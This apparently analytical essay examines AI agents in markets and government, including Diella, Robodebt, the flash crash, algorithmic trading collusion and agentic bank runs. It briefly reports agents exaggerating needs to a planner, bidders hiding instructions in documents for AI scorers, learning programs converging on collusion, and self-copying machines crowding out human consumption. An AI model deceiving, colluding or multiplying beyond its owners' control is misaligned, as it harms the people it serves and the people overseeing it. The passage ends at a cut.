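
A central planner who allocates goods by need gives AI agents a reason to exaggerate their owners' needs. Better AI doesn't remove this problem, and might make the lies more convincing. Suppose ten cars are plugged in on a street whose cable can charge only four of them overnight. If a planner gives the electricity to whoever needs it most, each car's agent, if loyal, will claim that its owner has to leave at dawn. But if the agents have to pay a price high enough that only four still want to charge,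 an agent that exaggerates could leave its owner paying more than the electricity is worth to her. Hayek, too, wrote that an economy needs "inducements" as well as information.

The planner could bypass the agents by reading the cars' batteries and the owners' calendars. This would expose some lies, but owners who knew about it could add misleading calendar entries. The planner could also charge for claims of urgency, but relying on these charges would bring back something very like a price. Economists study such rules in a field called mechanism design, which Leonid Hurwicz, a former student of Hayek's, helped to found.

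In a real chain, a manager might understate how much her café could sell so that headquarters sets her an easier target. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model leaves this problem out. In the model, the parties choose the form of ownership cooperatively, and once AI can record a manager's knowledge, headquarters can own that knowledge as easily as it owns an oven.

Kiesling also cites a simulation by Imas and Krishnan in which universal use of AI agents reduced welfare by 88% through congestion. Adding a price mechanism to the simulated market restored most of the gains. This suggests that agents need some way to allocate scarce resources. But Kiesling describes a comparison between agents with and without prices, which is weak evidence about how well a capable planner would do.

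### Knowledge that doesn't exist yet

In Hayek's account, prices pass on knowledge that someone already has. In Knowledge Problem's *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems*, Kiesling argues that markets also create knowledge, because people often don't know what they want until they have to choose. For example, few people could say in advance what they would pay for a can of sparkling water, but a traveller finds out when she sees one for $1.99 at an airport that also has a free water fountain.

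Cosmos Institute makes the same argument about new products. Sony's market research found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record, but Akio Morita, the company's co-founder, launched the Walkman anyway in 1979. No survey could have recorded the demand, because much of it arose only after people had seen the product.

This objection holds even if AI can record everything people know and people report it truthfully, since an honest customer would have told Sony that she didn't want a Walkman. But a planner could also experiment, by putting 10,000 Walkmans in shops and counting how many sell. The example also hardly supports leaving decisions to the "man on the spot", because Morita overruled his colleagues from the top of a large company.

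A planner would find it harder to allow experiments it considered foolish. In a market, an entrepreneur turned down by nine investors can ask a tenth or use her own savings, and if she is wrong, most of the loss falls on her and her backers. Under a single plan, one refusal ends the project everywhere. A planner with excellent AI might reject fewer good ideas, but nobody else could try the ones it did reject.

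### Who would hold the knowledge

Acemoglu (2023) doubts that AI could do everything a market does, but objects to central planning even if it could, because planning would concentrate so much power. He argues that in the famine of the early 1930s, which killed about five million Ukrainians, Stalin had enough information and used it to take as much grain as possible. Recording tacit knowledge and getting everyone to report truthfully wouldn't answer this objection, because farmers who hid grain to survive would have been worse off if the planners had known more.

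After Acemoglu discussed Hayek's argument on Twitter, Kiesling criticised him for treating it as an argument about computing power. In his article, Acemoglu agrees that Hayek was also concerned with how an economy creates information and adapts to change.

Acemoglu also worries that AI will centralise information in private companies. In 2023 he named Google and Microsoft and warned that much of humanity might come to rely on the same model. More companies now compete to make the leading models, which weakens the example but doesn't remove the problem. If half the cafés in a country used one company's agent to order stock and set prices, that company could learn much of what Hayek thought only local people could know. It would have this knowledge without any government having decided on central planning. (A later section discusses the political effects of concentrated ownership.)

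Acemoglu concludes that keeping economic decisions decentralised may require regulation, which Hayek's followers have usually opposed. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig mention one possible kind, rules that let people move their data between companies. A café owner could then switch to another company's agent and take her sales records with her. She might still lose what the first agent had learned from them, unless the rules covered that too.

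## Governments that delegate decisions to AI

A mother who claims a childcare benefit can't replace the agent that assesses her claim the way a café owner can replace an ordering agent they dislike. The government chose the agent, and no other office pays the benefit. The agent's principal is the public body, which may not notice a wrong refusal because the loss falls on the mother.

Because citizens can't take their claims elsewhere, most democracies protect them by requiring public bodies to have a legal basis for their decisions, give reasons, and allow appeals. An agency that stops someone's housing benefit has to explain why, while a shop that won't sell her a television does not. Language models make the duty to give reasons harder to fulfil, since a model can write a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

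### Drafting, recommending and deciding

An AI system *drafts* if it writes text that officials check and adopt as their own. It *recommends* if it proposes an outcome, such as refusing a permit, for an official to accept or reject. It *decides* if its output takes effect unless somebody objects.

| System | What the AI or program does | Who has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| US transport department | Drafts regulations | Officials |
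| United Arab Emirates' legal system | Drafts laws and recommends changes | Human lawmakers |
| Albania's planned procurement system | Prepares documents and analyses risk | Procurement committees |
| US Medicare trial | Recommends whether to cover a treatment | A clinician, if the answer is no |
| Australia's Robodebt | Decided that people owed money | Often nobody, unless the person objected |

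The table's first four entries rely on the governments' own descriptions of their systems, which may differ from practice. For example, an official with 200 recommendations to clear in a day may approve nearly all of them, especially if her manager asks her to justify only the cases where she disagrees with the AI.

### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on the Albanian government's website, e-Albania. In September, the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a cabinet member that would oversee all public procurement (the government's purchases from private companies). He promised tenders "100 percent free from corruption", according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025).

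Legally, Diella never became a minister. The president's decree of 15 September didn't list it in the cabinet, and made Rama responsible for "the establishment and functioning of the virtual minister". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) adds that Albania's constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. On 18 September, parliament approved the cabinet's programme with 82 of 140 votes. Fortune (2025) reported that opposition members banged on their desks until the speaker cut the debate short, then boycotted the vote.

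In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had made any real decisions. It was still answering simple questions and helping people find documents on the website. Almost a year after Diella's appointment, the head of the procurement agency told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development. Officials had only just finished writing its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The opposition Democratic Party has asked the Constitutional Court who would be responsible for Diella's decisions.

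In November 2026 the government introduced a new model of centralised purchasing, which Diella presented in a video message. Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model* reports that AI will analyse risks and prepare documents, and that Diella will keep a file on each company so that companies don't have to gather their papers again for every bid. A second system, Gjoni, will work on particular procurement processes. According to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama also said that losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand. The government's own account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, states that people will continue to make the decisions.

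This plan is much more modest than the promise of 2025, and probably better. Companies would welcome less paperwork, and officials can check documents an AI system has prepared. But the plan does little to support the claim that an AI minister would end corruption.

An AI system that scores bids can't take a bribe, but people can corrupt other parts of a tender. Suppose a city wants 100 buses, and a bribed official requires a driving range that only one manufacturer's bus can reach. A scoring system that applies this requirement correctly will choose that manufacturer. Someone could also alter the system's instructions, and a bidder could try to hide instructions in its documents, as some businesses did in Magentic Marketplace.

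The agency that built and runs Diella is under investigation. Prosecutors accuse senior officials there of rigging tenders in favour of a criminal group and taking kickbacks. By August 2026 they had charged the agency's director and deputy director but not indicted them, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development, and ABC Color found no sign that anyone had used Diella to commit irregularities.

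Prosecutors also suspect that somebody kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him drop appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Better scoring wouldn't have protected him. AI could still help investigators by searching thousands of contracts for suspicious patterns, such as two companies taking turns to win, but it would have to report to somebody other than the agency whose tenders it examines.

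### Regulations written in twenty minutes

The US Department of Transportation, whose rules cover aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, plans to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. ProPublica reported the plan in January 2026 after reading meeting notes and interviewing six staff members. The department's general counsel wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for review by the White House's regulatory office in 30 days. He said that getting a draft out of Gemini shouldn't take more than 20 minutes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published.

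At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing regulations. He typed in a topic, and Gemini produced something that resembled a proposed rule. One employee recalled that it seemed to lack the text that would become law.

Another employee said the presenter also called most of the preamble to a regulation "word salad". In the preamble, an American agency explains why it chose a rule and how it weighed the evidence. Courts read these reasons when someone challenges the rule, and can strike the rule down if the reasons are inadequate. If officials choose a rule and then ask Gemini to justify it, the published reasons may not be the real ones. The text could look better than a tired lawyer's draft and still fail to show that anyone had considered the evidence.

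Faster drafting also leaves less time to check each rule. An office with 4,000 hours a year for review could spend 200 hours on each of 20 rules, but only 50 on each of 80. The general counsel seemed to want more rules, saying "We want good enough" and "We're flooding the zone." The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. Researchers who spoke to ProPublica thought AI could be useful as a closely supervised research assistant, but the 30-day goal makes close supervision unlikely.

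The United Arab Emirates wants to use AI to draft laws and track their effects. Its system would combine the country's laws with court judgments and data from public services, then suggest changes. For example, if many tenants lost their deposits because of one ambiguous clause, the system could identify the clause and propose clearer wording. Officials project that AI could make law-making up to 70% faster, according to Akin's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws*. Mondaq's *Smart Legislation With Human Oversight* describes a process in which AI writes first drafts and flags conflicts with existing laws, and human lawmakers edit the result.

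The government has since put less emphasis on speed. Pinsent Masons reports that the white paper behind the system ranks "legislative coherence and clarity" above "faster law". The government wrote that paper with the consultancy PwC and the AI company Presight, according to UAE Legislation's *UAE Government launches at World Economic Forum in Davos its 1st Whitepaper* (2026). In January 2026, the cabinet's secretary-general said that authority must remain "firmly human" (UAE Cabinet, *Maryam Al Hammadi*, 2026).

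It is less clear who would find the system's mistakes. The Emirates have no elected parliament that can reject a law, so the system's data would have to reveal some of the mistakes that voters and opposition parties point out elsewhere. In June 2026 the government announced a single authority to manage digital government and oversee AI, reporting directly to the cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). That may simplify administration, but it means the same body both promotes AI in government and supervises it.

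### Paying companies to find savings

A mistaken draft can harm many people, but officials and the public can usually read it first. Decisions about individuals get much less attention. In January 2026 Medicare, the American public health insurance programme for older people, began a six-year trial in six states. In the trial, technology companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments, such as implanted nerve stimulators, meet Medicare's rules before Medicare pays for them. Only a licensed clinician can refuse coverage.

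The companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, though Medicare says it also considers the quality of their reviews. Patients can appeal a refusal but can't choose a more generous reviewer. The basic incentive still favours refusals, and the clinicians who confirm them work with the companies.

### How Robodebt found debts that didn't exist

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from 2015 to 2019 and used no AI in the modern sense. It compared the income people had reported to the welfare agency with their tax office records. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but the tax records often covered a whole year. The program divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

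Suppose a woman earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half. She correctly reported no income during that time. The program spread her A$13,000 over the whole year and concluded that she had earned A$500 a fortnight while on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar above A$100, she would appear to owe A$200 for each of 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. She owed nothing. (The benefit rule in this example is simplified.)

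In 2021 Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. It refunded the money and later agreed to pay compensation. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

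The mistake in the arithmetic was easy to see, but it took years to correct. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging income in this way was probably unlawful, but the government went ahead without changing the law. The agency expected people to disprove their debts, sometimes with payslips several years old. Many paid because they couldn't find the evidence or assumed the government was right.

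Appeals didn't stop the scheme either. Tribunal members repeatedly ruled against the averaging method, but their rulings were unpublished and settled only the case at hand. The agency didn't appeal, so no higher court considered the method, and the agency kept using it on everyone else. When one woman went to the Federal Court in 2019, the agency cancelled her debt before the court could rule. The government finally conceded another case that November.

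A language model might have avoided this mistake, since it could have read payslips or asked the woman when she lost her job. But Robodebt's error was in a single formula, which a lawyer could read and reject. An AI agent's error might appear only in some cases, such as when a claimant writes poor English, and nobody could find it by reading the program. Officials would have to compare many decisions to find it. They would also need a rule requiring them to reopen similar cases after a successful appeal, because otherwise the agency could keep correcting individual decisions without correcting the system.

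### Teaching an AI system to set taxes

The systems above apply policies or help officials write them. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), written mostly by Salesforce researchers, describes an AI system that searched for an income tax policy by itself. Economists have long studied the trade-off between equality and output in income tax.

In the main simulation, four workers with different levels of skill moved around a map, gathered wood and stone, traded them, and built houses for money. Each worker learned by trial and error to earn more money with less effort. A planner, also an AI system, set tax rates for seven income brackets at the start of each simulated tax year and divided the revenue equally among the workers. It learned which rates raised its own score. The workers and the planner had to learn together, because a tax rate that looks good at first may look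 bad once the workers adapt to it.

The planner's score was equality times productivity:

(1 − *G* × *N*/(*N* − 1)) × total income

*N* is the number of workers, and *G* is the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 if everyone has the same income. The part in brackets is 1 in that case and 0 if one worker has all the income.

Suppose four workers earn $10, $20, $30 and $40 without taxes. *G* is 0.25, equality is 0.67, and the score is 67. With taxes and transfers, they work less and end up with $18, $21, $24 and $27. *G* falls to 0.083, equality rises to 0.89, and the score is 80. The planner chooses the second economy even though it produces a tenth less. Someone who cares more about output could reasonably prefer the first. The AI can find tax rates that raise the score, but people have to decide what the score measures, and they disagree about it.

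The planner scored 16% higher than a well-known tax formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, even though the simulated workers learned to avoid tax by alternating between years of high and low income. More than 100 people also played a simpler version of the game for money, with tax rates based on the planner's. The AI's rates did about as well as Saez's on equality times productivity, and better on a measure that gives more weight to the poor. The 16% gain among simulated workers is therefore no reason to expect a similar gain among real taxpayers.

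The simulation had no companies, and its workers couldn't move abroad, hide income, look after a child or vote against the planner. Real people respond to tax in all these ways, and a planner may learn to exploit whatever the simulation leaves out. If workers can't emigrate, for example, the simulation will overstate the benefits of very high tax rates on the most skilled.

Language models can make the workers more varied. In *LLM Economist* (2025), Karten and colleagues gave up to 100 simulated workers personal descriptions based on American census data. Each worker decided how much to work, and another language model proposed tax schedules. The planner's schedules produced more total welfare than Saez's, and periodic votes by the workers increased the gain. But a description of a 45-year-old nurse doesn't make a language model respond to tax as she would. If the planner and the workers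 run on the same model, they may also make the same errors about how people behave. A government could use such simulations to find proposals worth testing, then try one in a small region before adopting it.

### Rights to a person and a reason

The European Union's main data-protection law, the GDPR, has applied since 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A member state can pass a law that allows such decisions, but the law must include suitable safeguards. If a company relies on a contract or the person's consent instead, that person can contest the decision and demand that a human review it.

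An agency may not be able to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by having an official approve everything. In a 2023 case about the German credit-rating company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on the score. The same reasoning might apply to a benefits office that almost always follows its AI system's recommendation.

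The GDPR protects individuals, so a company that loses a tender can't use this right. The right also doesn't cover regulations written by AI, because they aren't decisions about a particular person. In those cases people depend on procurement law, the courts, and the ordinary duty of public bodies to give reasons.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for "high-risk" systems, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits or examine asylum and visa applications. These systems must keep logs and allow effective human oversight. Public bodies must consider the effects on people's fundamental rights before they use such a system, and anyone the system harms can ask for an explanation. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include procurement in general, and oversight doesn't normally mean approving each decision, so DW's claim that a human must sign off every algorithm that influences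 public administration seems too strong. In any case, Albania isn't yet an EU member.

Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and asylum, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until December 2027, if an AI system stops someone's benefits in the EU, that person has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national administrative law.

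## Financial markets and errors that spread

In a financial market, one trader's mistake can cause another's. When a fund sells shares, it lowers their price, which may make a second fund sell too. Robodebt repeated one mistake hundreds of thousands of times, but a false debt in one household didn't cause a false debt in another.

This was already true when people did all the trading. AI agents could make it worse because they act faster than people can check and because many of them share a model, a data source or a supplier.

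### How one sale leads to the next

Four funds own shares in the same company, and the shares trade at $100. The funds paid different prices, but all four follow the same rule of selling everything if the price falls 5% below what they paid. Each fund's sale lowers the price by $3. A false report about the company then lowers the price to $95.

| Fund | Price it paid | Sells at or below | Price before its sale | Price after its sale |
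|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $95.00 | $95 | $92 |
| B | $97 | $92.15 | $92 | $89 |
| C | $94 | $89.30 | $89 | $86 |
| D | $91 | $86.45 | $86 | $83 |

The report lowered the price by $5, and the funds' sales lowered it by another $12. If the report had lowered the price only to $95.50, none of the funds would have sold. Each fund had a sensible rule for limiting its own losses, but only A sold because of the report, and each of the others sold because the previous fund's sale had lowered the price further.

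If more buyers were waiting and each sale lowered the price by $2 instead of $3, the price would be $93 after A's sale, and B would keep its shares. Buyers also need time to notice that a $100 share is on sale for $89. Some would probably turn up if each fund took a week to sell, but they may not if the whole sequence takes four seconds.

If all four funds had paid $100, they would have sold together, and the price would have fallen from $95 to $83 in one step. Agents that run on the same model may also misread a report in the same way (the section on AI buyers gives a formula for shared errors). The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators and central banks, warned in November 2024 that common AI models and data could make firms' trading more alike and so worsen market stress.

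### The flash crash of May 2010

The best-documented case of automated selling began at 2:32 p.m. in New York on 6 May 2010 and lasted 36 minutes. A mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of American shares. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied every E-mini trade that day and the three days before.

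The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. If the market traded 20,000 contracts in a minute, the program would try to sell 1,800 in the next, and if volume tripled, it would try to sell 5,400. High volume often means there are plenty of buyers, but that day some of it came from other programs trading with each other.

Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, whose programs trade constantly and rarely hold much for long. In the days before, 16 such accounts, out of more than 15,000 in the market, had made about a third of all trades. Together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they couldn't absorb an order for 75,000 contracts. They were soon passing the same contracts back and forth, which the official report, quoted by Mother Jones (2010), called a "hot-potato" effect. Shortly before the low point, they sold about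 2,000 contracts as the price fell further.

The E-mini lost more than 5% in four and a half minutes. By 2:45 p.m. buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, during which traders could still place or cancel orders. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 p.m. they were nearly back to where they had started.

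Some investors in individual shares did much worse. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Many of these trades came from ordinary customers, some of whom, much like the four funds, had left standing orders to sell if the price fell.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders' programs did not significantly change their behaviour while the price was falling. They held small amounts and traded quickly, as they had on calm days. The market could fail without any program malfunctioning. Regulators did not publish their findings until 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

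These were all single-purpose programs. The selling program couldn't judge whether a 5% fall in a few minutes made sense. A general-purpose agent might stop and ask its owner, but it might also sell sooner if it and thousands of other agents read the same alarming news story. The flash crash shows that automated trading can magnify the effect of one large order, but it's weak evidence about how language models would behave.

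### Trading programs that learn caution together

Automated traders can also distort prices on an ordinary day. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, simulated programs that use Q-learning, the trial-and-error method behind the pricing programs described earlier. In the main simulations, two programs knew an asset's true value and tried to profit from it. They traded alongside three other kinds of participant:

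- Noise traders buy or sell random amounts for reasons unrelated to the asset's value.
- Some investors ignore the latest news and buy whenever the price is below the asset's long-run average value.
- A market maker sets the price. It sees the total of the programs' and noise traders' orders, but can't tell who placed which.

A program's profit is (*v* − *p*)*x*, where *v* is the true value, *p* the price and *x* the number of shares it buys. Suppose a share is normally worth $100 but is worth $112 today, and each share the programs buy raises the price by one cent. (This keeps the market maker's rule fixed and leaves out the noise traders for now.)

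| Each program buys | Price | Profit per program | Share of the $12 in the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 shares | $108 | $1,600 | two thirds |
| 300 shares | $106 | $1,800 | half |

If the programs compete, each buys 400 shares, and neither can gain by changing its order alone. Both earn more if each buys only 300, but either could then earn even more by raising its order alone. A program that bought 450 while the other bought 300 would earn $2,025, and the other would earn $1,350.

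The simulated programs learned to trade cautiously in two ways. The first arose when there was little noise trading and many investors ignored the news, which let the programs use the last price to detect cheating. If a share worth $112 had sold for $106, both programs must have held back, so both did so again. If the price had been well above $106, somebody had probably bought more, and both programs traded aggressively for a while. This resembles the retaliation between the two kiosks. Dou and colleagues call it collusion through "artificial intelligence".

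When there is a lot of noise trading, a program can't reliably infer from the price what the other program did. The programs still traded cautiously, but in this case because a larger order can lose more when noise traders move the price. Suppose one program buys 300 shares. The second would earn $2,000 on average by buying 400 shares and $1,800 by buying 300. But if noise traders happen to buy 1,000 shares in the same round, the price jumps, and the second program loses $2,000 with the larger order or $1,200 with the smaller one.

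After such a loss, the program gives the larger order a low score and rarely tries it again, so it doesn't find out that the loss was bad luck. A lucky order gets a high score, but the program keeps using it and eventually corrects the score. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and the program abandons too many of the aggressive orders. Dou and colleagues call this "artificial stupidity".

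Both kinds of caution make prices less informative. In the example, the share price reflects half of the news instead of two thirds. A company whose prospects have improved would raise less money by selling new shares, and share prices would be a worse guide for investors choosing between companies. Liquidity was also lower in the simulations, meaning that an order of a given size moved the price more.

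Reducing the noise would not solve the problem, because it weakens the second kind of caution but strengthens the first. Better software may not solve it either. In one version, Dou and colleagues let the programs choose how advanced their own learning should be. The programs could all settle on less advanced learning, even though a program would have gained by upgrading alone.

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, argues that none of this is collusion, because collusion means a secret agreement and the programs had none. The objection is strongest for the second kind, in which no program punishes another. But prices are less informative whether or not the behavior is called collusion.

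A better reason for doubt is that the programs learned slowly. They needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down, which would take from about eight months to nearly 1,600 years at one trade a second. A firm could train its program in a simulation first, but it would have to simulate its rivals' programs too. The simulations show that such caution is possible, but not that it exists in any real market.

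### Bubbles and herding among language models

Traders who follow each other can also push prices too high. Suppose traders decide one after another whether a share is worth buying. Each has private evidence that is right 70% of the time and can see what earlier traders did. If the first two buy, the third should buy even if its own evidence points against buying, because two pieces of evidence outweigh one. Every later trader is in the same position and also buys, a pattern called *herding*.

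The first two traders are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their evidence cancels out and the next two start over. The herd is therefore wrong in 9 of 58 cases, or about 16%. If 101 traders had pooled their evidence and followed the majority, they would almost never have been wrong.

Language models might herd more or less than people do. La Nación's *Economía del comportamiento* summarises a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in which Google DeepMind researchers found that models changed their answer 13% of the time when they could see their earlier answer, and 34% when they couldn't. The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. An agent might therefore hold on to its own view or give it up too easily, depending on what its designer shows it.

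Economists have long studied bubbles by having volunteers trade an invented asset, and researchers now run similar experiments with language models. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), language models traded for 20 rounds in markets with either one model or several. Trading tended to be heaviest around the round with the highest price. Heavy trading therefore accompanied the mispricing, which suggests that active traders were not bringing the price back towards the asset's value.

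*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) argues that language models trade differently from people in such markets. If so, regulators can't rely on decades of experiments with human volunteers to predict how often AI traders will cause bubbles. Twenty rounds of trading with invented money are also a poor substitute for a real market, where a fund can run out of cash and its owner can switch the agent off.

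### Agents that move bank deposits

Households could set off a cascade by moving their bank deposits. At American banks, current accounts pay an average of about 0.1% a year and savings accounts 0.4%, while some online banks pay 3.3% to 5%, according to figures cited by La Nación. A family with $10,000 in an average savings account earns $40 a year and could earn $330 to $500 at one of those online banks. Most families leave their money where it is because moving it is a nuisance, but an AI agent could compare rates every night and do the paperwork.

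If AI agents automatically moved households' cash to the best-paying accounts, banks would lose the cheap deposits that fund their loans. Torsten Sløk, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo Global Management, called this possible outcome an "agentic run" in September 2026.

JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion of deposits that earn no interest, according to a Financial Times article quoted on the blog gulzar05. Paying 3% on them would cost the three banks $47 billion a year, almost half their combined earnings, and that money would go to their customers. The real cost would probably be lower, since households and companies need some of the deposits to pay bills and wages.

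A hypothetical bank shows why this could be dangerous as well as expensive. It has $1 billion of deposits and $100 million of its owners' money. It has lent out $900 million at 5% and holds the other $200 million in cash. Interest on the loans brings in $45 million a year, staff and buildings cost $20 million, and paying depositors 0.4% costs $4 million, which leaves a profit of $21 million. If the bank has to pay 3% to keep its depositors, it loses $5 million a year.

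If the bank doesn't raise its rate, and agents withdraw $600 million in a week, its cash covers only $200 million. It has to sell loans to raise the other $400 million. Buyers know it is in a hurry and pay 80 cents on the dollar, so it has to sell $500 million of loans and loses $100 million, which is all of its owners' money. The remaining depositors now have good reason to withdraw their money too.

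Unlike in the example of the four funds, nobody has to make a mistake, because each agent correctly finds its owner a better rate. Deposit insurance covers up to $250,000 per customer at each American bank, so most families have little reason to flee a weak bank. But it doesn't discourage them from moving to a better-paying one, and it may even encourage them, because their money is just as safe at an unfamiliar online bank with the same insurance.

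The withdrawn money stays in the banking system. The online bank now has $600 million more to lend and might buy some of the first bank's loans. The first bank could also borrow from the central bank against its loans instead of selling them cheaply. The harm depends largely on how quickly the money leaves. Over five years, the same withdrawals would be ordinary competition, and the first bank could shrink or raise its rates gradually.

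Bank runs caused by AI agents remain hypothetical. Few people let an agent buy a television without approval, and fewer would let one move their savings. Runs can be fast even without AI. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in a day. A software update is probably the most likely way for agents to cause a run. If a popular assistant began offering to move idle cash automatically, millions of customers might accept in the same week.

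### Halts, limits and stress tests

A trading halt gives buyers time to enter the market. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange where E-minis trade, credits its five-second pause with letting traders place the orders that led to the recovery. The company was praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its account. Five seconds gives a person little time to react, so many of those orders probably came from other programs. American stock exchanges now also pause trading in a single share after a sharp move, and in all shares if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day.

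A halt in one market doesn't protect the others. In 2010 many individual shares kept falling after E-minis had begun to recover. A halt also does little if nobody wants to buy. In the example of the four funds, B would still sell after the pause unless new buyers had raised the price above $92.15. And no exchange can pause withdrawals from thousands of banks.

Position limits, which cap how much one trader may hold, don't help much when many traders use the same agent. If each of the four funds could own only half as many shares, A's smaller sale would lower the price by $1.50, to $93.50, and B wouldn't sell. But if four more funds with the same purchase prices and the same rule owned the other half of the shares, the price would still fall to $83.

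Delays suit deposits better than shares. A bank could offer a higher rate to customers who agree to give 30 days' notice before withdrawing money, which would give it time to collect loan repayments or borrow. An agent's provider could also spread its customers' transfers over several weeks. The customers would lose a little interest, and anyone who needed their savings urgently would have to have a way around the delay. A badly designed delay could start a run if agents moved money early because they expected the bank to restrict withdrawals later.

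Using different models should help if they respond differently. If fund C had bought shares at $89 instead of selling them, the cascade might have ended there. But no fund has much reason to choose a worse model for the sake of variety. Regulators would also need to know which firms use which model.

In a stress test, regulators examine how a bank or a market would fare in a crisis. They could ask every bank to show that it would survive losing 30% of its household deposits in a week. They could test trading agents by running the actual models in a simulated market, publishing a false report there and counting how many sell. They would have to repeat this test after each major update to the models.

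Testing one agent at a time would miss the main danger. The high-frequency traders of 2010 would probably have passed such a test, because they behaved much the same during the crash as on the days before it. Regulators would have to test many agents together in a market with a large seller and few buyers.

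## Whether an automated economy still serves people

An economy could stop serving people over several decades without a sudden crisis, such as a bank run, that people would notice within days. Every AI agent might do what its principal asked while the economy as a whole produced less and less of what people want.

### Why markets have served people

Factories make televisions because people have money to buy them, and workers have money because employers need their work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this dependence on people as customers and workers does more than good intentions to keep an economy useful to them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and workers have received about 60% of national income for over a century.

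People can also withhold their money and their work. A shop that treats its customers badly loses sales, and an employer that treats its staff badly may face a strike. This pressure has never worked perfectly, because markets respond to money rather than need.

If AI agents did most of the work, wages would shrink and so would most households' spending. A strike would cost employers little. Kulveit and colleagues describe two possible outcomes. In the milder one, people live as well as today or better but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In the harsher one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

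### Machines that make more machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) presents a mathematical model in which people own every firm and all the electricity but end up with nothing to consume. Machines can make consumer goods or more machines. People decide how much electricity each machine gets, but the machine's software determines how its output is divided and copies itself onto every machine it makes. A well-behaved machine makes one replacement for itself and then only consumer goods. The problem starts when a copying error creates a machine that makes slightly more than one new machine.

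Suppose there are 1,000 machines that each last a year. Each normally makes two units of output, one new machine and one consumer good. Ten have the error, so each of those makes up to 1.2 new machines before it makes any consumer goods. Owners can't tell which machines have the error, so every machine gets an equal share of a fixed supply of electricity. With *N* machines, total output is 2 × √(1,000*N*), which grows more slowly than *N* because the electricity supply is fixed.

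| Year | Faulty machines | Total output | Consumer goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2,000 | 998 |
| 10 | 62 | 2,051 | 987 |
| 20 | 383 | 2,344 | 894 |
| 30 | 2,296 | 3,626 | 102 |
| 40 | 3,002 | 3,996 | 1 |

The other 990 machines keep replacing themselves. For the first 20 years, consumers would hardly notice. By year 40, there are so many machines that each gets only enough electricity to replace itself. Total output has doubled, and almost all of it is machines.

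If buyers could read each machine's software, the market could prevent this. The faulty machines would sell for nothing, so their owners would give them less electricity, and the machines would disappear. But buyers would probably have only a rough record of what a machine had produced. Ely and Szentes prove that no imperfect record is enough, however accurate it is.

To see why, suppose the record of how many copies a machine made can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, with the likelihood of an error falling linearly to zero at 0.1. A well-behaved machine makes one copy, so its record never shows more than 1.1, and buyers can safely scrap the offspring of any machine whose record does. A machine that makes 1.05 copies exceeds the limit 12.5% of the time, so its line shrinks by about 8% each generation. One that makes 1.01 copies exceeds it only 0.5% of the time, so its line grows by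 about 0.5% each generation. Lines that make only slightly too many copies can therefore keep growing, which is enough to upset the efficient economy, and the only stable outcome is one in which machines make nothing but machines.

Hadfield and Koh call this a stark failure of the first welfare theorem. Under that theorem's conditions, a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off.

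### What the result depends on

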